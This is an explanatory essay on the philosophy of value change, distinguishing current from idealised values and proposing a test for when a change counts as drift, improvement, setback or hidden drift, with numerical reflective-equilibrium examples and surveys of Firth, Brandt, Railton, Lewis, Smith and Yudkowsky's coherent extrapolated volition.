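# Idealised and Current Values: How Value Drift Differs from Value Improvement

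## What are current values and idealised values?

Philosophers who study how people's values change often distinguish a person's current values from their idealised values, which are what the same person would value after thinking the matter through, well informed and clear-headed. Ordinary confusions show why they need both notions. Suppose Giovanni believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that no morally relevant difference separates the two situations. At least one of these beliefs must be false, but Giovanni has not noticed, so he keeps buying suits. He agrees that his views should not contradict one another, so we can find fault with them without appealing to an outside moral standard.

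Giovanni's convictions are part of his *current values*, the evaluative attitudes he now holds and bases his decisions on. Besides explicit moral opinions, these can include desires, commitments, plans and caring about somebody, though theories differ over which matter most. Current values can be mistaken, as Giovanni's are, and they don't cover every question. Most people have no settled view about what they owe to those who will live in a thousand years, because none of their decisions has ever seemed to depend on it.

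An *idealisation procedure* is a specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning and reflection, starting from their current values. One version supplies every relevant fact. Another has the person vividly imagine what they know only as a statistic, or argue with able opponents until nothing new comes up. *Idealised values* are what the person would value at the end of the procedure, and they serve as the standard for judging the current ones. The standard applies even if nobody goes through the procedure, and no human could complete the more demanding versions. Philosophers disagree about what the procedure should contain and whether it would leave each person with a single set of values.

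Philosophers posit idealised values mainly to explain how people can be wrong about what to value. Most people take seriously the worry that they have spent ten years on the wrong thing, but that worry would make no sense if wanting something, or believing it valuable, were enough to make it valuable for them. Moral realists can easily explain such mistakes, because they hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks and that people sometimes fail to see which. Philosophers who doubt that there are such facts still want to allow for mistakes, and many of them adopt idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would value it after idealisation. The standard then comes from an improved version of the agent and keeps some connection with what moves people to act. It also resembles the way people already deliberate when they consult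 a slightly idealised self, for example by asking "what would I think of this if I weren't so angry with him?"

A realist can also use the idea of idealised values. What a more careful and well-informed version of a person would value may be good evidence of what is valuable, even if their valuing it does not make it valuable. The two camps disagree about where idealised values get their authority, but they can still agree that a person's current values fall short of their idealised ones.

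The notion of idealised values would be pointless for some imaginable agents. Discussions of the subject sometimes feature Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its architecture, so anyone can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot. Humans seem to have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires, habits and second thoughts are tangled together, and the hope behind idealisation is that a person who could work through them properly would arrive at something coherent.

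### Four ways of being wrong

Giovanni is one of eight cases that one philosopher listed to show the appeal of idealising subjectivism. Three of the others, Alfred, Betty and Harriet, go wrong in different ways.

Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but he doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. His attitude rests on a false belief about the world, and if he knew the truth, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does.

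Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she knew this, she would reject her passion. The cause may be excellent, and all her beliefs about it may be true, but she doesn't understand her own motives. Whether her passion is a mistake depends largely on how she would respond to learning about them. Another woman might make the same discovery, reflect that plenty of people come to good causes through their friends, and carry on as before, in which case the discovery would not have exposed a mistake.

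Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. She may know all the relevant facts, including those about herself, and she isn't inconsistent, since a person can want something and wish not to want it. Her trouble is that she disapproves of one of her own desires. The natural conclusion that an idealised Harriet would have lost the spite assumes that her wish about her desires has more authority than the desire itself, though both are only things she wants. Part of the conclusion's appeal may come from the reader's own dislike of spite. Suppose instead that a man feels sorry for his struggling co-worker and wishes he were more hard-hearted. If idealising his values always meant fulfilling his wishes about his desires, he would lose his pity, and far fewer people would call that an improvement.

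Giovanni's three convictions contradict each other, so he must give one up, but the contradiction doesn't determine which. In the original example, he would give up the claim that the two situations are alike, which lets him keep both of his verdicts and go on buying suits. Someone else with the same convictions might keep that claim and stop buying suits, and would also end up consistent. So two people can start with the same opinions and have different idealised values, because they differ in how firmly they hold each opinion.

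### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Alfred's error is simpler than the others. On the most natural reading, he wants a conscious animal to be happy and takes Doggo to the park as a means to that, but the trip makes no animal happy. Once he learns the facts, he will act differently, but he will still want animals to be happy. Someone who drinks petrol believing it is gin makes the same sort of mistake, since they still want gin after discovering the error. We can describe such errors by comparing what the person wants with what the action brings about, with little need for idealised values.

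That comparison doesn't help with Harriet. She wants her co-worker to fail, and facts about how to bring that about, or what would follow, have no bearing on her complaint against herself. Giovanni's problem is also a conflict among his moral convictions, and it would remain even if he knew everything about suits, ponds and charities. To say that someone is mistaken about an end, something they value for its own sake, we need a standard other than that end. Idealised values are meant to supply that standard.

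Whether a mistake is about means or ends depends on how we describe what the person wanted in the first place, and people are seldom clear about that themselves. Alfred might love Doggo in particular and care little about the happiness of animals in general. The news about the aliens would then remove one of his ends. Or perhaps Betty wanted Beatrice's admiration all along and supported the cause to get it, in which case her mistake was about means.

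The distinction between correcting people's factual beliefs and correcting their ends matters even if it is blurred, because the easy cases can make the hard ones seem more plausible than they should. Almost everyone accepts that better information would correct the petrol drinker, who is mistaken about what is in the glass. It doesn't follow that information and reflection would correct people's ends in the same way. On a subjectivist view, there is no comparable fact about which ends are right, only about what the person would come to value, so it is much harder to say which changes count as corrections.

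The best-known description of how people revise their ends by thinking is *reflective equilibrium*, a method the political philosopher John Rawls named in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person working back and forth between considered judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to govern those cases. A considered judgement is one made in conditions that favour judging well, such as when the person is informed, calm and has nothing to gain. When a judgement and a principle clash, the person may revise either, and the work stops when the two agree. That final state is also called reflective equilibrium. The encyclopedia's current entry allows considered judgements at every level of generality, up to first principles. Giovanni would be using the method if he compared his verdicts about the pond and the suit with his belief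 that the situations are alike, and adjusted one or the other. Some idealisers hold that the equilibrium a person would reach in this way determines that person's idealised values. Others treat it only as a sign of what is valuable.

### The question of 2019

Philosophers had discussed idealised selves for decades, but contrasting them with "value drift", as this report does, goes back to an exchange on two internet forums. In May 2019 Marisa Jurczyk asked *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Jurczyk was studying value drift for her undergraduate thesis and had found two definitions that did not match.

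The broad definition, which she took from the podcast Global Optimum, is any change in values, whatever its cause or direction. *Value Drift & How to Not Be Evil Part I* covers the effects of ageing and conformity, and how evil behaviour makes a person's values worse. The second part, released in April 2019 (Global Optimum, 2019), discusses whether people should expect their values to get better or worse over time. That question would be odd if drift were bad by definition. LessWrong's reference page, *Value drift*, is nearly as broad. It covers both people and AI systems, and adds only that the changes are often unintended.

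The narrow definition comes from Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), where value drift means becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things. Savoie expressly excluded changes of cause or method, so someone who stopped giving to a charity that works on AI risk and gave the same amount to one that distributes malaria nets would not have drifted. He sorted 38 people he had met during his first year in the movement by how large a place it had in their lives, using share of income as a rough proxy. After five years, nine of the 16 people at about 50 per cent were still there, as were eight of the 22 at about 10 per cent.

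These are one man's acquaintances, and he admitted that they were a convenience sample. A more serious problem for defining the term is that his figures record what people did. A commenter objected that someone who cares as much as ever, but has moved to a city with nobody to work with, has not changed their values. Savoie largely agreed. He suggested separating "value change" from "action change" and said he had been using "value drift" to cover both. In the replies to Jurczyk, Darius Meissner made much the same distinction, using "lifestyle drift" for changes of circumstance that make values harder to carry out.

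Neither definition helps much in answering Jurczyk's question. The narrow one nearly answers it in advance, at least for altruists, since Jurczyk herself remarked that a loss of altruistic motivation seemed almost certainly bad on balance. The broad one covers too many kinds of change for a single answer. Larks, a forum member, listed some of them. A person may think hard about two conflicting values and decide to put one first. A blow to the head may alter someone's personality. Years of propaganda may wear a citizen down into loving the leader, and a social climber may adopt an opinion because it carries status, without noticing why. Larks thought people's answers to Jurczyk would depend on how common they believed each of these to be, and suspected that most apparent cases of honest reflection were really the result of propaganda or status.

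One respondent on LessWrong answered that any change from one set of values to another is bad by the old values and good by the new ones, whatever the two sets contain. This implies that the change Giovanni makes on noticing his contradiction is bad by his old values, yet he would probably thank whoever pointed out the contradiction while he still held those values.

Another answer on LessWrong avoided this result by distinguishing two senses of "values". It described current values as those of an actual person facing particular decisions, who cannot judge many things accurately by them. Idealised values are a general way of judging situations, derived by idealising the current values, and they show how the current values ought to work. A person's current values can therefore fall short of a standard derived from those same values, and a change that brings them up to that standard is not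 a loss by that standard. The answer reserved "value drift" for a change in current values that also changes their idealisation.

This stricter sense overlaps only partly with each of the looser ones. Alfred's change of heart about Doggo is value drift in the broad sense but, so far as the story goes, not in the strict one, because idealisation would have produced the same change. A volunteer who moves to a new city, stops giving and regrets it would count as a drifter in Savoie's figures, although the values that person would have on reflection may not have changed. If propaganda won a devoted altruist over to an equally selfless but quite different ideal, that person might drift in the strict sense without being counted in Savoie's figures.

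The other senses of "value drift" remained in use alongside the strict one, even in Jurczyk's own work. *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA* (Jurczyk, 2020), which reports on her thesis, uses the term mainly for movement away from the values of effective altruism. The members she interviewed tended to think such drift was most likely in the general population, less likely in their own community, and least likely in themselves.

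## When is a change of values an improvement, and when is it drift?

We can turn the strict sense of "value drift" from the 2019 LessWrong answer into a test. Let *v* be a person's current values before a change and *w* their current values after it. Let *I*(*v*) be the idealised values that the idealisation procedure yields when it starts from *v*. The change is value drift if *I*(*w*) differs from *I*(*v*). It is a value improvement if *I*(*w*) is the same as *I*(*v*) and *w* is closer to *I*(*v*) than *v* was.

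For this to work, *v* must include a person's opinions, how firmly they hold each attitude, and how readily they would revise it, because people who share Giovanni's opinions can have different idealised values from his.

After an improvement, there is still only one idealised standard for assessing the change, but after drift there are two, and the change may be good by one and not by the other.

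The test allows for two cases besides improvement and ordinary drift, the two people usually think of. One is a setback, in which *I* stays the same and current values move further from it. Suppose a woman reads a false report that a children's charity steals its donations, and she comes to despise the cause. Full information would undo the change, so her idealised values have not changed. The setback may still do harm, since she may cancel her donation before anyone corrects the report.

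The other neglected case is hidden drift, in which *I* changes but the person's present verdicts do not. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Value Deathism* argues that a gradual loss of our values is as bad as a sudden one. One commenter on the post imagined aliens who alter how humans will respond to future moral arguments but leave every current opinion alone, and thought that people could never know it had happened. That is probably too strong, since records of how people used to respond to arguments might reveal the change, but nobody would notice it by examining their present opinions. Another commenter compared such a change to the replacement of Newton's theory of gravity by Einstein's, which left the great majority of predictions intact. Two people's values could likewise agree on every case either has ever met but differ on one that nobody has faced yet.

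All four kinds depend on the result of a change, whatever caused it. A slick and misleading argument could alter what someone would value on reflection, so the claim that moral arguments preserve a person's idealised values while blows to the head don't may be right only as a rule of thumb. And if an idealised Harriet would have lost her spite, then a head injury that removed the spite and changed nothing else would count as an improvement. Some readers will resist this, because Harriet didn't reach the change by reasoning. The test can still explain why head injuries would very rarely improve someone's values, since very few of the ways in which a brain can change match the change that reflection would have made.

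### An example in two numbers

A small model, invented for this report and not based on psychological data, shows how rare such luck is. Suppose Giovanni has noticed his contradiction and now rates the strength of his duty to the distant child from 0 to 1. When he pictures the case itself, he rates the duty at 0.4. The general standard he draws from the drowning child, that distance makes no difference, implies 0.8. Call the case judgement *j* and the figure implied by the standard *s*.

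In each round of revision, Giovanni moves *j* towards *s* by *a*(*s* − *j*) and *s* towards *j* by *b*(*s* − *j*), where *a* and *b* are positive and add up to less than 1. Here *a* measures how readily he lets the standard correct his verdict on the case, and *b* how readily he lets the verdict correct the standard. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, so he trusts the standard more. The gap starts at 0.4, so the first round raises *j* by 0.12 to 0.52 and lowers *s* by 0.04 to 0.76. The second brings them to 0.592 and 0.736. Each round shrinks the gap by 40 per cent, so the two numbers converge on a common value, *L*. This value is a fixed point, a state that the rules of reflection no longer change.

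We can find *L* without running through the rounds. In any round the quantity *bj* grows by *ab*(*s* − *j*), and *as* shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the sum *bj* + *as* never changes. At the end, when *j* and *s* both equal *L*, the sum is (*a* + *b*)*L*. Hence

*L* = (*bj* + *as*)/(*a* + *b*).

With Giovanni's numbers this is (0.04 + 0.24)/0.4, or 0.7. If the idealisation procedure consists only of these rounds, 0.7 is his idealised value. It is a weighted average of his two starting opinions, with a weight of three quarters on the standard and one quarter on the verdict. We can now apply the test to several changes, each starting from his original position.

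| Change | *j* | *s* | *L* | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | |
| One round of reflection | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Improvement |
| A step of the same size the opposite way | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.70 | Setback |
| An outside influence raises the verdict | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Drift |
| *a* and *b* trade places | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Hidden drift |

The outside influence might be a week among generous friends whose approval Giovanni enjoys. It brings his verdict much closer to 0.7, where it ought to be by his own idealised standard, but it is still drift, because his reflection will now end at 0.75. His verdict is closer to 0.7 through the first four rounds than it would have been without his friends' influence, but it is further away from the fifth round on. Anyone who judged the influence by its early effects would call it an improvement.

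This verdict assumes that the idealisation procedure doesn't include weeks among generous friends. Suppose instead that the influence was a film that showed Giovanni true and relevant facts about the distant child's life. A procedure that supplies all the relevant facts would have given him those facts anyway, so his idealised value was never 0.7, and seeing the film may be an improvement. The same move from 0.4 to 0.6 can be improvement or drift, depending on what the procedure includes.

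According to the 2019 answer, most changes in current values alter their idealisation, while changes that follow the path of idealisation do not. In the example, *L* stays at 0.7 only if the standard falls by a third as much as the verdict rises. Reflection always meets this condition, because each round moves the two numbers in exactly that proportion. A change with an unrelated cause will almost never meet it, which is why the head injury would need so much luck.

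Most changes are drift in this example because each of Giovanni's starting opinions permanently affects the result. If reflection always led to 0.7, wherever a person began, then no nudge to the verdict or the standard would be drift. Alfred's case is a little like this. His starting belief about Doggo hardly matters, since he will learn through the procedure that Doggo is a robot. So whether most changes are drift depends on how much a person's starting point affects the result of idealisation, which the definition of drift doesn't specify.

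The author also held that drift can change idealised values to fit a mistake, so that the mistake becomes permanent. The swap of *a* and *b* in the last row of the table has this effect. Giovanni's verdict of 0.4 was originally 0.3 too low, and reflection would have corrected it fully. After the swap, he trusts his verdict more than his standard, so reflection raises it only to 0.5. He then stays 0.2 below his original idealised value, but has nothing left to correct because he has reached his new one. If he became completely unwilling to let the standard correct him, *a* would be zero and the standard would fall to meet the verdict. He would then settle at 0.4, with the original shortfall of 0.3 uncorrected.

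The timing of the change also matters. If *a* and *b* trade places after one round of reflection, Giovanni ends at 0.58 instead of 0.5, and if they trade places after four rounds, he ends at about 0.67. A change in how someone weighs their opinions can do damage only while those opinions still conflict. Reflective equilibrium can also sometimes settle on a mistake without outside interference, so drift is only one way an error can become locked in.

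### Degrees of drift and several end points

The test is very strict because it gives only a yes or a no. A change that moved *L* from 0.7 to 0.7001 would be drift just as much as one that moved it to 0.5. If nearly every change moves the end point by some amount, then people drift constantly, and the word loses most of its use as a warning. The obvious repair is to measure how far *I*(*w*) lies from *I*(*v*). The generous friends moved Giovanni's end point by 0.05 and the swap moved it by 0.2, so the swap was the more serious drift. We could then also recognise the benefit of a change that shifts the end point by 0.001 and brings his verdict closer by 0.2. Most people would gladly accept that trade, but the current test counts the change only as drift.

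This repair needs a way to measure distances between values. The example uses numbers for this, but real values don't come with a scale, and it is hard to say whether Harriet would change more by losing her spite than Betty would by losing her cause. The definition of improvement has the same problem, because it relies on the word "closer". As long as *L* stays fixed, Giovanni's verdict and standard always move towards it or away from it together. If he had a third opinion, a change could bring one of the three closer and take another further away, even if the end point stayed the same. Somebody would then have to decide which opinion mattered more before calling the change an improvement or a setback.

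Giovanni also reaches a single end point in the example only because he revises both opinions at once. If he revises them one at a time, correcting the verdict first in every round and then adjusting the standard to the corrected verdict, he ends at about 0.72. If he starts each round with the standard, he ends at about 0.69. He starts with the same opinions in both cases and holds them equally firmly. Even this simple model shows path dependence, meaning that the end point of reflection depends on the order in which things happen.

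One response is to specify an order in the procedure, though it isn't obvious what would make one order better than the other. Another, which suits anyone who doubts that real people have a single end point, is to let *I*(*v*) be a range that here includes both 0.69 and 0.72. The test would then need a further change. If Giovanni happens to begin with the standard and keeps to that order, he can no longer reach the higher end point. His range has changed, so this would count as drift under the test as stated, even though he only reflected in one of the permitted ways. It would be more reasonable to count a change as drift only if it let him reach an end point outside the original range. Choosing among the end points inside the range would be neither drift nor improvement.

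### Changed beliefs and changed mappings

*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* is a forum post about whether civilisation is heading for a good future or a terrible one. In the discussion of the post, a commenter wrote that most of what we call bad values in humans comes from mistakes in reasoning about the world and moral philosophy, and that future reflection could be expected to correct them. A participant then proposed another way to divide changes of value, splitting "value drift" into changes in a person's beliefs about logical and empirical questions and changes in what the person would value given each set of beliefs they might hold.

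Alfred's change of heart came from a change in his beliefs. His mapping had always made him care about Doggo's happiness if Doggo was conscious and not if Doggo was a robot, and the news only told him which was true. Historical changes are harder to classify. A commenter on *Value Deathism* pointed out that our ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, and thought that they would change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. The commenter is right if our ancestors disapproved because they believed that loans ruin borrowers. But if they thought it vile to profit from a neighbour's need, however well things turned out, learning about the economy would not have changed their minds, and only a change in their mapping could have produced the modern view.

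Decision theorists draw a similar line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, separates doxastic change, in which new beliefs lead to new preferences, from valuational change, in which a person's basic evaluations change. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may drop that preference on ceasing to believe that it does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of doxastic change in 1977. The person assigns a utility *u* to every possible world, meaning every complete way things might be. The desirability of a proposition *X*, written *U*(*X*), is the average of *u* over the worlds in which *X* is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each of them is. When the person comes to accept a proposition *A*, the new desirability is

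*U*<sub>*A*</sub>(*X*) = *U*(*A* ∩ *X*),

which is the same average taken only over the worlds where *A* is true as well.

Suppose someone might win a trip to Florida, and they give a sunny trip a utility of 10 and a rainy one 2. If they think the chance of sun is three in four, the trip's expected utility is 8. If they then learn that it will rain, it falls to 2. They may no longer prefer the trip to some other prize, although they like sun and dislike rain as much as before. In Jeffrey's model *u* never changes, so a person could revise many preferences without changing their mapping.

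*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) examines how much of real life such a model can cover. The thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that we can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility relative to tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. Bradley compared three models. In the most restrictive, only a person's information changes. The second also lets their prior beliefs change, meaning roughly the beliefs they bring to new information. Only the third, which he called generalised conditioning, lets fundamental desires change. If Becker's thesis were literally true of people's minds, everyone would share one unchanging mapping, and people would want different things only because their beliefs and circumstances differed. The forum commenter's optimism about bad values is a milder version of the same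 idea.

There are good reasons to doubt that changes in belief explain every change in preference. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer tax accountancy. They take seriously the possibility that only our information ever changes, but argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new pleasures replace a child's favourite activities, and calls it strange to suppose that only beliefs change in such cases. Someone who thinks fundamental preferences are fixed can reply that the child always wanted to be useful and has since learned more about accountancy. But with enough ingenuity, someone could tell a story like this about any change, so the ease of telling it is poor evidence that it is true.

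People's actions often don't show whether their values have changed. For example, two donors, Nadia and Ruth, might both pay for malaria nets and ignore a long-shot research project. Both give the project one chance in 10,000 of saving 10 billion lives, which makes it worth one million lives on average. Later, Nadia comes to think that the chance is one in ten. Ruth's estimate stays the same, but she has begun to care about people in the far future, and the project's success now matters to her as much as saving 10 trillion lives would have before. Each now values the project at one billion lives, and they make the same donations, even though only Ruth's values have changed.

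If a person's idealised values are whatever their mapping gives for complete and true beliefs, then the forum proposal comes close to the test, because a change of belief can never be drift and a change in the mapping usually will be. But the two don't coincide, because a change of belief may be an improvement or a setback, depending largely on whether the new belief is true, and the proposal groups both together. Another participant in the discussion wondered whether the commenter's claim about bad values might also hold for good ones, in which case correcting people's mistakes could make them lose their kindness along with their cruelty. Not every change in the mapping is drift, either. If Alfred came to feel differently about what he would owe Doggo if Doggo were an angel, his idealised values would stay the same, since Doggo isn't one.

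Harriet is a harder case for the proposal. If she thinks about her spite and loses it, she may have learned nothing new about the world, so her mapping seems to have changed, yet idealisation might have made the same change. To count this as a change in belief, we have to treat "what would I want if I thought this through?" as a logical question whose answer she is working out. This seems reasonable by analogy with someone running a very long computer program. They may have no idea at first what it will finally print, but they form better estimates as they work through it, even though the program stays the same. On this view, a person's current values are their best guess so far at their idealised values.

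But Giovanni's verdict can't be only a guess about where his reflection ends, because it supplies a quarter of *L* and so affects the result, whereas a guess about what a program will print has no effect on what it prints. Whether the belief-and-mapping split and the test agree about cases like Harriet's therefore depends on whether current values are evidence about idealised values or part of what idealised values are made from. Realists can easily treat them as evidence. Idealising subjectivists have to treat them as at least part of what idealised values are made from, since on their view a thing's value for a person depends on where that person's own attitudes lead.

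Changed beliefs can even produce drift if the idealising procedure does little to correct them. Suppose a man comes to believe that his teacher is never wrong, and so dismisses every objection to what the teacher says. His idealised values will stay the same if the procedure gives him all the facts, because those include the teacher's errors. But if it only has him reflect carefully on what he already believes, he will reach different values than he would have before he came to trust the teacher completely, so his idealised values will have changed.

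## What determines a person's idealised values?

Whether the man who came to trust his teacher completely has drifted depends on which idealisation procedure we use. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree about what the person should learn, which of the resulting attitudes count, and whether the idealised judge has to be a version of that person.

### From the ideal observer to coherent extrapolated volition

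In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed the most impersonal standard. On his view, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) calls the theory dispositional, because the truth of a moral claim depends on how such an observer would react, and absolutist, because the standard is the same whoever makes the claim.

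Value drift can't occur on Firth's theory. His ideal observer isn't an improved version of Giovanni or Harriet, so nothing that happens to either of them can change the observer's reactions. In the notation of the test, *I*(*v*) is the same for every *v*. Even brainwashing can only move a person's values closer to that standard or further from it.

Richard Brandt started from the person's own desires. In 1979 he described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). A person can do this without a therapist, by bringing the facts to mind clearly and repeatedly. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. Brandt distrusted reflective equilibrium because it gives weight to the moral opinions people already hold, and he wanted to subject desires only to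 "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

Suppose a single bite makes a woman dislike all dogs. If the facts about dogs would remove the dislike, then on Brandt's account she has suffered a setback. If the bite affected her so deeply that no amount of information would remove it, the dislike survives cognitive psychotherapy and is now one of her idealised values, so she has drifted. This result is awkward because the more thoroughly something conditions a person, the more likely the resulting desire is to pass Brandt's test.

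Asking what a fully informed person would want raises a different difficulty. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't want a map, but a lost tourist still needs one. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore imagines an ordinary person, A, becoming A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about how to achieve his goals. Railton asks A+ what he "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position, so A+ would want a lost A to want a map even though A+ doesn't want one himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton chose this wording to avoid the conditional fallacy, the error of defining something by what would happen under conditions that would themselves change it.

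Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) discussed two more accounts in their symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. In his contribution, reprinted as Lewis (1999), David Lewis says that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. By valuing something, he means wanting to want it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible, which doesn't require knowing everything about the world.

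On this account, Harriet's spite was never one of her current values, because she wants her co-worker to suffer but doesn't want to want it. If she lost the spite, her desires would change but not her values. But if she stopped minding the spite, and still wouldn't mind it after imagining everything clearly, her values would have drifted, even though she would feel just as spiteful.

Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis described his general position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis denied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this. His denial matters for value drift because, if he is right, people can say that their descendants would value the wrong things after a general change of heart, even though the descendants would endorse those things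 under their own ideal conditions.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that to judge that you have a reason to do something is to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made their desires more coherent and unified. Smith wanted to reconcile three claims that look plausible separately: moral judgements express beliefs, they have some necessary connection with being motivated to act, and motivation requires desire. They seem to conflict because it's hard to see how a mere belief could guarantee a desire. On Smith's account, if you believe that your fully rational self would want you to help, and you don't want to, you are incoherent by your own standards.

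Smith also expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances, and he accepted that there would be no moral facts if they didn't. If he was right, reflection leads everyone to the same moral values whatever values they start with, so nobody's moral values can drift, as on Firth's theory. This is true by definition on Firth's theory, but on Smith's it depends on his prediction that reflection would bring people to agree.

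In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should act on humanity's shared wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He began with the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B.

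Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but he actually hates Steve and has invented the justification. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. It would have mattered to Brandt whether the facts alone could dissolve the hatred, while Yudkowsky can also take into account Fred's hope of becoming a better man.

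Yudkowsky also limited the authority of idealised selves. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and thought that very distant versions of us should have much more power to veto an action than to demand one. He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people made new decisions, and wanted an AI to leave those options open. So he accepted that some changes in idealised values are part of growing up, even though the strict test would count them as drift.

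### One professor, three verdicts

Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, retold by Velleman (1988) in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, shows how much the choice of account matters. The professor would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that aversion.

To make this a case of changed values, suppose that the professor felt no tie to Harvard when he arrived, but twenty years of flattery have given him an attachment he now values for its own sake. Suppose also that he would lose this attachment if he looked clearly and repeatedly at the facts, including the facts about the flattery. He will never do this, and he would be wretched for years if he moved to Los Angeles. He has also always wished he were the kind of man who could belong somewhere, and has thought himself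 shallow for being ready to move whenever a better offer came.

On Brandt's account, the professor's attachment is a setback because his current values have moved away from his idealised ones. His idealised values have stayed the same, since cognitive psychotherapy would have left him free to go before the twenty years and would do the same now.

Railton's adviser, A+, has to consider the professor as he is, including his misery. Twenty years ago A+ would have wanted him to be willing to leave, but now A+ would want him to want to stay. His idealised values have changed, so he has drifted. A defender of Railton could reply that A+ always wanted him to live where he could be content, and that only the means have changed. This reply works if we describe the professor's values in general terms, but it's harder to defend if A+ would want him to love Harvard for its own sake.

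On Yudkowsky's account, the same attachment can be an improvement. Extrapolation would give the professor greater knowledge, which would remove the part of the attachment that rests on flattery. It would also make him more like the man he wished to be, who has a real loyalty to the place where he works. He had that wish before he formed the attachment, so his idealised values already included such a loyalty, and he is now closer to them.

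The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because Brandt was defining rational desire, Railton was defining a person's non-moral good, and Yudkowsky was defining the wishes that a powerful helper should act on. But anyone who tells the professor that his values have drifted has to say which of these they mean.

### Can one mind compare many lives?

Rosati (1995) groups Brandt and Railton with Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls as defenders of "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She observes that these accounts seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives, because the advisor knows what each life would be like and can say which they prefer, even if we can't consult the advisor. She and David Sobel both doubt that such an advisor could exist.

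In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls an example he used in 1994. To compare all of someone's possible first kisses, the adviser would need to know what each would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. After trying several, the adviser is no longer such a person. Whole lives present the same problem. A woman who has been a banker won't experience a convent the way someone does who entered at eighteen and never knew anything else. We could imagine erasing the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But it's unclear how anyone could judge while remembering hundreds of incompatible lives, or why their preference should settle what is good for a woman who has lived only one.

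In Rosati's version of the objection, what a person can appreciate depends on their temperament. An adviser could know from the inside what it is like to be both a shy scholar and a combative trial lawyer only by having been each of them, at least for a time. Such an adviser may have no settled character, or one quite unlike that of the person seeking advice. We can then reasonably ask why that person should defer to the adviser.

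One way to answer these objections is to require less of the idealised person. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required accurate imagination but not full information. These weaker standards are enough for many questions. If someone has never wanted pineapple but would love it if they tried it, we can say that pineapple would be good for them, and that acquiring the taste would be an improvement, without knowing what they would want after experiencing many different lives.

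But this answer causes problems in the cases people worry about most. When someone gives up medicine for music, or loses a religious faith, we would have to compare whole lives to say whether the change brought them closer to their idealised values. If no one could make that comparison even in principle, *I*(*v*) has no definite content on the question, and the change is neither improvement nor drift. Sobel conceded that idealisation loses much of its rationale wherever it can't accurately acquaint someone with the options, though he still thought informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible available.

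### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why someone who denies that there are independent truths about value should care what an idealised self would want. He compares idealisation to maintaining a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a well-maintained watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and there would be no such reason to maintain it.

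Subjectivists say a person's attitudes make things valuable for them, and Enoch thinks this leads to a dilemma. Subjectivists can easily explain why actual desires matter, but relying on actual desires gives absurd results. For example, if a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but would be miserable with him, it implies that marrying him would be good for her. Idealised desires give better results. But if subjectivists idealise only to get those results, they seem to have adjusted the theory to fit answers they already accepted on other grounds.

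Enoch considered the defence that people already idealise, since those who are unsure whether something is worth having often try to imagine it more fully. He replied that they probably do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that it already has a value they can discover. He allowed that a subjectivist who openly proposed revising our ordinary idea of value would be in a better position.

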